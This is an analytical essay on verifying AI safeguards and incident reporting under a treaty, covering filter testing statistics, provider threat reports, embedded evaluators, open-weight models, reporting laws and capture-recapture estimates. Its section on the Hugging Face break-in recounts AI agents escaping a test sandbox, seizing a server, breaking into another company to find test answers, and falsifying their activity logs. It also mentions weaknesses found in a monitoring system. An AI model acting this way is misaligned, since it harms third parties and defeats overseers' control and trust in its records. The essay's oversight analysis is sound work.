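A safeguard can work whenever it is tested and still not cover all of a provider's traffic. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the scale at roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted those people.

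The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off logging of what they would have flagged, so no alert reached a reviewer. Anthropic later ran a different classifier over the transcripts it still had. That classifier flagged 62 transcripts, excluding authorised tests, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. This is reassuring about the outcome, but it relies on the second classifier and the company's own reading of the transcripts.

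A foreign inspector who tested Anthropic's public service during those eleven months would have found the filters working. The inspector would have needed a list of every route to the model, and a test of each, to find the gap. The recomputation methods that can show which model ran could also have exposed the gap, because the records would have had no filter verdicts.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it works | How it can still fail |
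|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Written rules, customer files | Test applications that should fail do fail | A genuine customer shares its access |
| Regional limits | List of blocked countries, records of refused connections | Test connections from blocked countries fail | Users disguise their location |
| Input and output filters | The software, records of its verdicts | Prohibited test requests fail on every route to the model | An attacker finds a request nobody tested |
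| Account monitoring | Staff, alerts, stored records | Staff notice test accounts quickly | An attacker uses several providers |
| Bans | List of closed accounts | Banned testers cannot return | The user moves to an open-weight model |

A regulator with little money will tend to collect the evidence in the second column, because it is mostly documents. The evidence in the third column requires people who can design realistic tests, and it goes out of date whenever the provider changes the model or the filter.

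### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose a Verifier makes 300 independent attempts to get prohibited help from a model, and the safeguards block all of them. If the safeguards failed 1% of the time, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The Verifier can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when no attempt succeeds, the upper bound is three divided by the number of attempts, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 attempts.

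A failure rate of 1% may be too high for the most dangerous requests. At that rate, a service that received 100,000 prohibited requests a month would answer 1,000 of them. The bound also assumes that the tests resemble what real users send and that they are independent, but 300 rewordings of one question are closer to a single test.

Attackers are a bigger problem for this calculation, because they don't stop after one refusal. A low average failure rate is therefore weak evidence that they will be kept out. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider closes the account after five refusals, the chance falls to about 5%, assuming the person can't come back. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, and a request that works once may work every time and for other people too.

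Having skilled testers look for weaknesses is therefore more informative than running a fixed list of requests. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its models inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has fixed some of them. Such a search can prove that a safeguard is weak, but if the testers find nothing, it can't give a reliable failure rate, since a better team or a longer search might have succeeded.

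### Ten real cases and 10,000 false alarms

Rare misuse is difficult to review even with a very good filter. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 10 are prohibited. Its filter catches 99% of prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted ones. It will probably catch all 10 prohibited requests, but it will also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged request in a thousand will be prohibited.

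Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. If the filter only refuses to answer, one honest request in a thousand fails, which most customers would tolerate. If a human reviewer spends five minutes on every alert, the reviews take 833 hours, or about five months of work for one person. If the 10 million requests were a single day's traffic, the reviews would take more than 100 full-time reviewers.

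A small agency with five reviewers could review about 480 alerts a day. It could ask for a stricter definition of an alert, but a filter that raises fewer false alarms usually misses more real cases. It could also run a second classifier over the 10,000 alerts. If that classifier kept 99% of the real cases and only 1% of the false ones, about 110 alerts would remain, a little over a day's work for one person. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, but in practice they often misclassify the same requests.

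Looking at accounts instead of single requests helps in some cases. Suppose the 10 million requests came from 100,000 customers who each sent 100, and false alarms were random. A list of customers who triggered three or more alarms would include only about 15 honest ones, and a criminal who sent all 10 prohibited requests from one account would be on it. But false alarms aren't random, because a biology teacher or a security researcher will trigger the filter repeatedly. The list would also miss a criminal who needs only one answer.

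Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search through roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for cases in which one of its models had broken into a real system. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them. A human would need about 380 working years to read those at five minutes each, so Anthropic had Claude do it. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as serious. A small agency would need the transcripts and a capable model to repeat this work, and the best model available might belong to the company it is inspecting.

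Most agencies could more realistically let the provider's staff review the alerts, and audit their work. The agency could check a random sample of the reviewers' decisions and add some prohibited requests of its own to see whether the reviewers catch them. It couldn't learn much by sampling the traffic that the filter had passed, because the filter in the example misses an average of one prohibited request in every 100 million.

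### Who sees misuse

Most public evidence about how people misuse AI models comes from the models' providers. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described the Russian research center and a separate Iranian campaign. The Iranian operators pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026.

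OpenAI could see much more of the Russian operation than its targets could. The account holders mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for unnamed superiors, describing their work and boasting about its results, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Officials in Argentina or Bolivia might have come across a fake document, but they had no way to connect it to a ChatGPT account. Even a careful analysis of the center's publications would have missed the connection, because employees did much of the published research themselves.

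OpenAI found links to a Russian organisation but did not attribute the campaign to a specific group, and it did not identify the people behind the Iranian accounts. It also did not name the publications that ran the Iranian articles, so a government that wanted to check its findings would have to ask OpenAI for more information.

Operators may also use more than one company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) says that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that a Chinese influence operator had used several AI models. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI learned about a wider effort because the same user asked for help editing status reports. The refusal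 is good evidence that a safeguard worked once, but it doesn't show that the campaign stopped, since the user could ask another company's model.

AI developers now publish these threat reports regularly. In August, OpenAI announced more bans on Russia-linked accounts in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. According to WDBO, a broadcaster that summarised the report, the users involved included spyware vendors and state-sponsored propagandists, and some had attempted research that could have led to biological weapons.

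A Verifier can take a provider's published misuse reports as evidence that the provider looks for misuse and sometimes finds it. The reports don't show how much the provider missed, and the provider chooses which cases to publish. A company with poor monitoring would have less to report, so if a treaty counted each reported case as a breach, it would penalise the companies that monitor most thoroughly.

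Inspectors could check some company figures against outside records. For example, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, and the clearing house should have its own count. About 84% of the reports came from matching files against known illegal images. Inspectors could test that method fairly easily with a list of known files, but no equivalent list exists for requests to help with a cyberattack.

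Governments can ask for the underlying logs but may not get them. In an August 2026 letter about three incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked outside companies, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that the company had not yet released the relevant logs. Members of the US Congress can at least call the company's executives to a hearing, which a foreign regulator usually can't.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

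In the second half of 2026, the largest American developers began letting outside assessors work inside their offices. This arrangement is the closest existing equivalent to the inspections needed to verify a deployment duty, although the developers admit the assessors voluntarily.

METR's reviews of Anthropic give some idea of how non-public access changes an outside assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the company's internal report. Misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is a different problem from misuse by customers, but guarding against either depends on monitoring. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate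 for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto that review or remove parts of it, but did neither. A later review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The assessors could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made these redactions.

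Here, too, the private report was less reassuring than the public one. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, according to the private report, the true figure was plausibly above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Someone who read only the public report would probably have assumed a lower number.

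Work on the misalignment review had started before Anthropic announced more generous terms on 15 October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes those terms, which give a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It also expects evaluators to hold no equity in the company. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

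OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

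OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees the terms fall short of the promise.

For misuse prevention, the main advantage of working inside a company is being able to check whether its safeguards are applied everywhere. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, including whether its monitors cover every deployment. Someone with an employee's access might have found the contractor platforms where Anthropic's filters were off. Preparing for outside review can also uncover problems.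 While gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic found the set of transcripts containing its fourth hacking incident, a set that an earlier search had missed.

So far, Apollo Research and Transluce have agreed to study how models behave, and neither pilot covers misuse by customers. A treaty could use similar teams to study misuse, but it would have to give them a right of entry that a company couldn't withdraw. Other governments would also have to trust the assessors' conclusions without seeing the evidence. Allies may accept that, but China would be unlikely to accept it from an American nonprofit working under an American company's redaction rules.

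Assessors also add a security risk, because they become another target for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems. METR (2026) believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

### Models without a provider

All of these checks assume that users access the model through a provider. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where there is no account to close and nobody else holds the logs. The user can also switch off any filter that came with the model.

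Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried to move the safeguard into training by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement.

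This kind of safeguard is easier to test in one respect, because once the weights are public, any government can run the hacking test as often as it likes, without the developer's permission and without wondering whether the developer recognised the tester. Governments can therefore check the 81% figure, but nobody can check the 90.5% figure unless Moonshot lets them test a version trained without the filtering. Inspectors would also have to examine the training data to confirm what the filtering removed, and they could miss a small forbidden portion, as Baker and colleagues warn about data rules in general.

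The test measures the model as released. People who download it can train it further with little computing power, and some of them may restore part of the ability that Moonshot removed. Restoring missing knowledge is harder than undoing a refusal, so filtering the data probably offers more protection than training an open-weight model to refuse. The difference would depend on the user's skill and data. An 81% score suggests that many users wouldn't need to restore anything.

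Open-weight models also weaken the controls on other models. ai.rud.is says that Mythos 5 remains invitation-only while GLM 5.3, which the blogger considers equally capable, is freely available. If that comparison is right, a criminal who fails Anthropic's identity checks loses little by using GLM 5.3 instead. But if closed models stay some months ahead, access control gives defenders roughly that long to repair their software.

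A treaty could still place duties on companies that run open-weight models for paying customers, since those companies have accounts and logs like any other provider. It could also require tests before a developer publishes the weights, when inspectors can still ask for changes. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, twelve days after releasing the model, and by early December the model led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot can close accounts on its own service, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

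## Checking that incidents are reported

If safeguards fail and a model does damage, its developer can still report the incident to governments. A duty to report incidents is less demanding for a company than a duty to prevent them, and the reports would help treaty partners judge how well the other deployment duties were working. However, a treaty body can't tell from a report of no incidents alone whether there were none, the state's regulator missed them, or the regulator hid them. Suppose three states each report that they had no serious AI incidents last year. The first had none. The second had 20, but its regulator had only a 5% chance of hearing about each one, and so a 36% chance of hearing about none. The third also had 20, and its regulator knew about all of them but didn't disclose them.

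Larger numbers of reported incidents are not much easier to interpret. A state that opens a hotline will probably report more incidents the next year, even if its AI systems have become safer. States may also count incidents differently. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events when models in its hacking tests acted against real targets in ten runs. A government could report these as nineteen incidents, as ten, or as a single incident caused by a badly designed test.

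A report of zero can be wrong even when nobody intends to deceive. California asks its state agencies to declare the high-risk automated systems they use, and in 2025 they declared none. A year later, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report* (2026) listed six in use, including one that detects unemployment insurance fraud. LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reported that the state had failed to declare some of these systems the year before. Six more agencies declared systems, then withdrew them after deciding that the systems didn't meet the legal definition. These agencies were only listing software they ran themselves, which should be easier than counting accidents at private companies.

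### Who must report, what, when, and at what cost

To enforce a reporting duty, a government must specify who has to report (the addressee), which events they have to report (the trigger), how quickly (the period) and what happens if they don't (the consequence). If the addressee is unclear, a bank and its AI provider can each assume that the other will report. If the trigger is vague, a company can decide that its incident doesn't qualify.

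California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

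The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
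- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. In September 2025, the San Francisco Public Press described an earlier, broader version of New York's bill that could have covered the theft or "escape" of a model before anyone was hurt.

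The European Union's AI Act has two reporting duties. One falls on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the largest ones, and the other on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Both cover "serious incidents", which include a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act sets no fixed deadline for providers of the largest models, but developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise a first report within two days if critical infrastructure is affected, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

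| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Period | Consequence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Provider of the model | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider of the system | Serious incident | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | Penalties that each member state sets | High-risk rules postponed until December 2027 or later |
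| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None of its own, but following it helps to show compliance with the Act | In use, voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
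| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Same as California's | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Of these rules, only the one for high-risk systems reaches much beyond the largest developers, and it applies to almost nothing until the high-risk rules start. Under the others, a hospital that harms a patient through its use of a general-purpose model has no duty to report it. The American laws could change soon. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would create a federal duty to report critical safety incidents and restrict state rules for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws.

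Outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents have been reported under the California law. The Office of Emergency Services has until 1 January 2027 to begin publishing anonymised annual summaries, and it had published no count by early December. At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to Mission Local. She also said that none of the frontier companies had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. Companies might therefore be complying even if they have filed no reports.

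### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented test of these laws came in July 2026. OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which did most of what followed. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products and confined the AI agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, to look for the answers to the problems.

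The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents in training runs exploit a flaw in an internal software server to reach the internet | An internal team at OpenAI saw some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the hacking test, and on-call staff decide the test can continue | OpenAI's responders |
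| 5 July | After a second alert, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the server, and shut it down | OpenAI's responders |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, once its own monitoring detects them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public, but not who was responsible |
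| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their two investigations | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a detection system that uses language models to pick out real threats from routine security data. The company had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, fixed the flaw and reported the incident to law enforcement, but it didn't know which model was behind the attack. Commercial models refused to process real attack commands, so its staff analysed the log with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own hardware.

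OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because it knew they were stolen. It also recognised the storage account and the name of OpenAI's server from its own investigation. Until then, Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it, and OpenAI knew that its agents were misbehaving but hadn't identified the victim.

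Under a treaty, those two sets of records could easily be in different countries. Two regulators could receive honest reports of the same incident and fail to connect them unless the reports included technical traces such as server names and account details. California's law requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Shared alerts like those the Paris Call promises would need to contain more. Arnold and Llerena add that some American state laws restrict what regulators may share from companies' assessments of their internal models, whereas the EU Act lets European authorities exchange information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

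#### Why California's law didn't apply

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the state assembly hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had been hurt, so only the fourth category, a model that deceives its developer, could have applied. Arnold and Llerena, who had gone through its conditions in July, thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI or might simply have used every means they had to solve the problem. OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking skills, but probably not an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests arguably didn't apply. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk.

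Late that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published their findings. Mission Local reports that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That makes deception easier to argue but still doesn't settle whether the catastrophic risk condition was met. Arnold and Llerena object to the structure of the test, because a company may need to investigate for weeks before it knows whether a model deceived it, and a report is meant to start that investigation.

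The EU code's trigger is broader. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and GPT-5.6 Sol was commercially available, so this incident could plausibly have required a report within five days. The role of the unreleased model makes this less certain.

The reporting deadline would have mattered as much as which incidents had to be reported. If California's law, with its 15-day deadline, had covered any loss of control over AI agents, and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report would have been due on 4 August. If the 15 days had started with the administrator-level break-in of 5 July, they would have run out on 20 July, a week after the agents had finished their attack on Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline starting on 5 July would have expired on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face's production systems began. To help prevent that attack, the regulator would still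 have had to read the report, understand it and call OpenAI within those three days.

OpenAI admits that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Its incident-response leaders didn't yet understand the significance of the message board where the agents were sharing tools and stolen credentials. Taken separately, the events of May, June and early July may have looked like technical faults. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's law and the EU Act, which found that neither has a way to combine related incidents that individually fall below the threshold, and neither requires near misses to be reported. Either provision might have caught this case earlier.

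#### Who investigated, and what they could ask

Most of the public record exists because the two companies chose to publish it. OpenAI (2026) added to its announcement on 28 and 29 July, saying that its models had used exposed credentials for four accounts at four other services during the incident, and for a few more in other tests. Hugging Face published a technical reconstruction on 27 July, which ran to 23 pages when printed (Fortune, 2026). Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, thinks Hugging Face was right to keep its first notice tentative, since it was still assessing the effects on its customers. A reporting duty that required an early notice and a fuller later report would suit the way such evidence emerges.

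OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings and let METR and Redwood Research study the models' behavior. Mission Local reports that the two nonprofits could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards or its response worked. A regulator enforcing a reporting duty would mainly need to know what the company knew and when, and the agreed terms did not cover this. California's attorney general announced a separate investigation. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI but mostly didn't get them.

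Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did, and none of them triggered California's law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In early September, Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the hijacking. A count of public incidents at the end of June would have included none of these cases. The number jumped in the following weeks partly because companies and journalists had started looking for incidents.

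California may now widen the range of incidents that companies must report. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, asked officials for advice on making companies report a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the recent ones. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which would expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown. The legislature would have to act on these proposals.

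Arnold and Llerena would go further and require a short report of anything likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected capability or a failed safeguard. Officials could then demand details about the cases that worried them. This rule would clearly have covered the Hugging Face break-in, and probably the events of 5 July. It would also produce far more reports, and a small agency might overlook an important one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how officials sort incident reports among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Under the current law, officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

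### Looking for the missing reports

A treaty body can check a state's list of incidents against records that others compiled. News coverage is the cheapest source. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from press coverage, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that scans news articles automatically, and its counts have also risen sharply since January 2025. Schwab and colleagues cite both as signs of a trend rather than as complete records.

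Neither source can be compared directly with a state's official count. Both include deepfakes, faulty chatbots and other events that a treaty might not cover, so somebody would have to apply the treaty's trigger to each case. Both also depend on journalists, so a country with a small or censored press will appear to have few incidents. The agents' message board at OpenAI would not have appeared in either source in May, because no reporter knew about it. Members of the public could fill some of the gaps, but the Georgetown research center CSET found only two organisations that were actively collecting AI incidents from citizens.

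Records from AI providers are closer to the source, and the treaty body could compare them with countries' own incident lists. If a provider tells California that its model helped shut down a port in another country, and the shutdown isn't on that country's list, the treaty body could ask why. The comparison could also reveal incidents that a deploying company complained about to the provider but the provider never reported. However, few countries that deploy AI have a binding reporting duty that would produce such a list.

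Courts and insurers learn about incidents from people seeking compensation, who have a reason to come forward when the company doesn't. An insurer may also investigate before it pays. Lawsuits can take years, so court and insurance records would probably be more useful for checking old reports than for finding recent omissions. The records would also be incomplete, because many lawsuits end in confidential settlements and victims who don't know that an AI system was involved won't mention it.

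Employees are often the first to know about an incident. California's law bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the attorney general or a federal authority that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who is eligible. An engineer who came across the agents' message board while fixing a software server might not qualify. The narrow reporting trigger weakens the protection further, because an employee who reveals an incident the company had no duty to report hasn't exposed a breach of that duty.

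Inspectors could also audit a company's internal records. Reading raw logs would take enormous effort, so it might be better to start with the alerts that staff investigated and closed. Suppose a developer closed 2,000 alerts last year without reporting any of them, and 2% should have been reported. If inspectors reviewed 150 at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one reportable alert. In such an audit, inspectors could have questioned decisions like the one OpenAI staff made after the alert of 27 June, when they traced the activity to the agents and let the test continue.

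An audit can't recover information the company never recorded. Dubach similarly says of the Hugging Face findings that a search of the reviewed logs may show no bulk theft of data even though some data left. At OpenAI, the agents had also falsified some of the records. Companies would therefore need to keep copies of important logs where their own models can't change them, and inspectors would have to check that they did.

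### Estimating how many incidents nobody reported

Comparing two incomplete lists of incidents can give an estimate of how many are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see what share of a second catch has marks. If 40% of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about 40% of all the fish.

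Suppose a state reports 40 incidents and an independent monitor finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The state reported 12 of the monitor's 30 incidents, or 40%. If it also reported 40% of all incidents, its 40 reports imply a total of 100:

40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 would be on neither. Even if the method's assumptions hold, this estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 matches. A standard approximation puts the total between about 65 and 130.

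The most doubtful assumption is that the lists are independent. An incident covered in the newspapers is easier for the monitor to find, and the state is also more likely to report it, because denying it would be embarrassing. The estimate will then be too low. Suppose there were 220 incidents, 60 of them publicised. The state reports 40% of the publicised incidents and 10% of the others, which gives 24 and 16 reports, or 40 in total. The monitor finds half of the publicised incidents and none of the others, which gives 30. If its finds are otherwise random, they will include half of the 24 publicised incidents that the state reported, so 12 incidents will be on both lists. These are the same figures as before, so the estimate is still 100, less than half the true total, and the state appears to report 40% of its incidents when it reports only 18%.

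A monitor that draws on different sources would do better. Audits of closed alerts, for example, can find incidents that journalists never heard about. Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. This might happen if the monitor looked mainly for incidents the state had left out.

Matching the lists requires enough detail to recognise the same incident on both. If the monitor missed three of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise from 100 to 133. California's annual summaries will be anonymised, so an outsider may not be able to match anything. Arnold and Llerena favour letting companies submit anonymous, combined reports, so that thorough monitoring doesn't count against them. That could encourage honesty but would make the reports harder to check. If the regulator held the identifying details in confidence and did the matching itself, governments could encourage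 honesty and still check the reports, but a regulator that was hiding incidents would then be checking its own list.

Capture-recapture can't estimate a total for a state that reports nothing, because no incident can be on both lists, but the monitor's list is still useful. If it contains 30 incidents that clearly met the trigger and the state reported none of them, the state probably reports fewer than 10% of such incidents. If the monitor's list is also empty, the treaty body can't tell whether there were no incidents or neither the state nor the monitor looked hard enough to find them.

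### How much goes unreported in medicine

Medicine has faced the same problem for decades. Many countries ask doctors to report suspected side effects of drugs to a national agency. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, a 2006 systematic review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, covered 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared these reports with the side effects found by more intensive methods. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

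Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in general practice, where a median of 80% went unreported in the studies that looked at them separately. In hospitals, the median was still 95%. A serious outcome therefore doesn't guarantee a report, even from trained professionals who usually face no penalty for filing one. CSET likewise concluded that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents.

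AI incidents may be reported more or less reliably than drug side effects. A developer may be able to tell from its logs exactly what its model did, whereas a doctor often can't tell whether a drug or the disease caused a symptom. There are also few frontier developers, and regulators can threaten them with fines. But a company reporting an AI incident is usually reporting on itself, while a doctor is reporting on somebody else's drug. If AI incidents were reported at the median rate in Hazell and Shakir's review, a state's 40 reports would represent about 670 incidents.

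## Which states would carry deployment duties and what they can monitor

The main objection to role-based schemes is that they give the duties that are hardest to verify to the states least able to monitor them. A state that reports 40 incidents may have had 40 or several hundred, depending on what its authorities could detect.

The charge combines three independent claims: duties on the use of AI are harder to verify than limits on training, AI-deploying states would bear those duties, and those states have the least monitoring capacity. The first is mostly right, because misuse can consist of a few replies from a model, while a banned training run takes at least tens of thousands of chip-days. But there are exceptions. For example, inspectors can check whether a provider keeps identity documents for its customers more easily than they can judge a developer's training plan.

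### Who would bear a duty on use

The definition of deployment in a treaty would determine which states carry deployment duties. Suppose a criminal in Kenya uses an American company's model, running in a South African data center, to defraud customers of a Kenyan bank. A treaty could hold the United States responsible because the provider is there, South Africa because the chips are there, or Kenya because the use and the damage are there.

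If the duty falls on the user's state, Kenya has to supervise a service that its officials can't inspect, and the charge is strongest. The charge fails if the duty instead falls on the provider's state, which has the most power over the company.

Most existing national rules govern how AI is used. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions where no company has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The sample includes the European Union, Britain, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. Of the 127 prohibitions they found, 90 ban a particular use of AI, 24 ban a capability and 13 ban a harmful outcome. Only the EU and South Korea attach duties to a property of the model. The others cannot license or tax the companies that build the models, so they have concentrated on the banks, platforms and public bodies they can regulate. A treaty that built on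 these laws would probably give such states duties over how AI is used.

At a threshold of 10^26 operations, only two of the roughly 190 members of the United Nations, the United States and China, develop models that qualify. A duty on use would also apply to American and Chinese users, so deploying states would not be the only ones with duties that are hard to check. But a deploying state without large data centers would have few other duties, so its partners would find it hard to check most of what it promised.

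### Where the AI chips are

A state's monitoring capacity depends on whether it can enter the relevant data centers, what its laws allow, whether it can obtain providers' records, and whether it has skilled staff. Access to data centers is the easiest of these for outsiders to measure.

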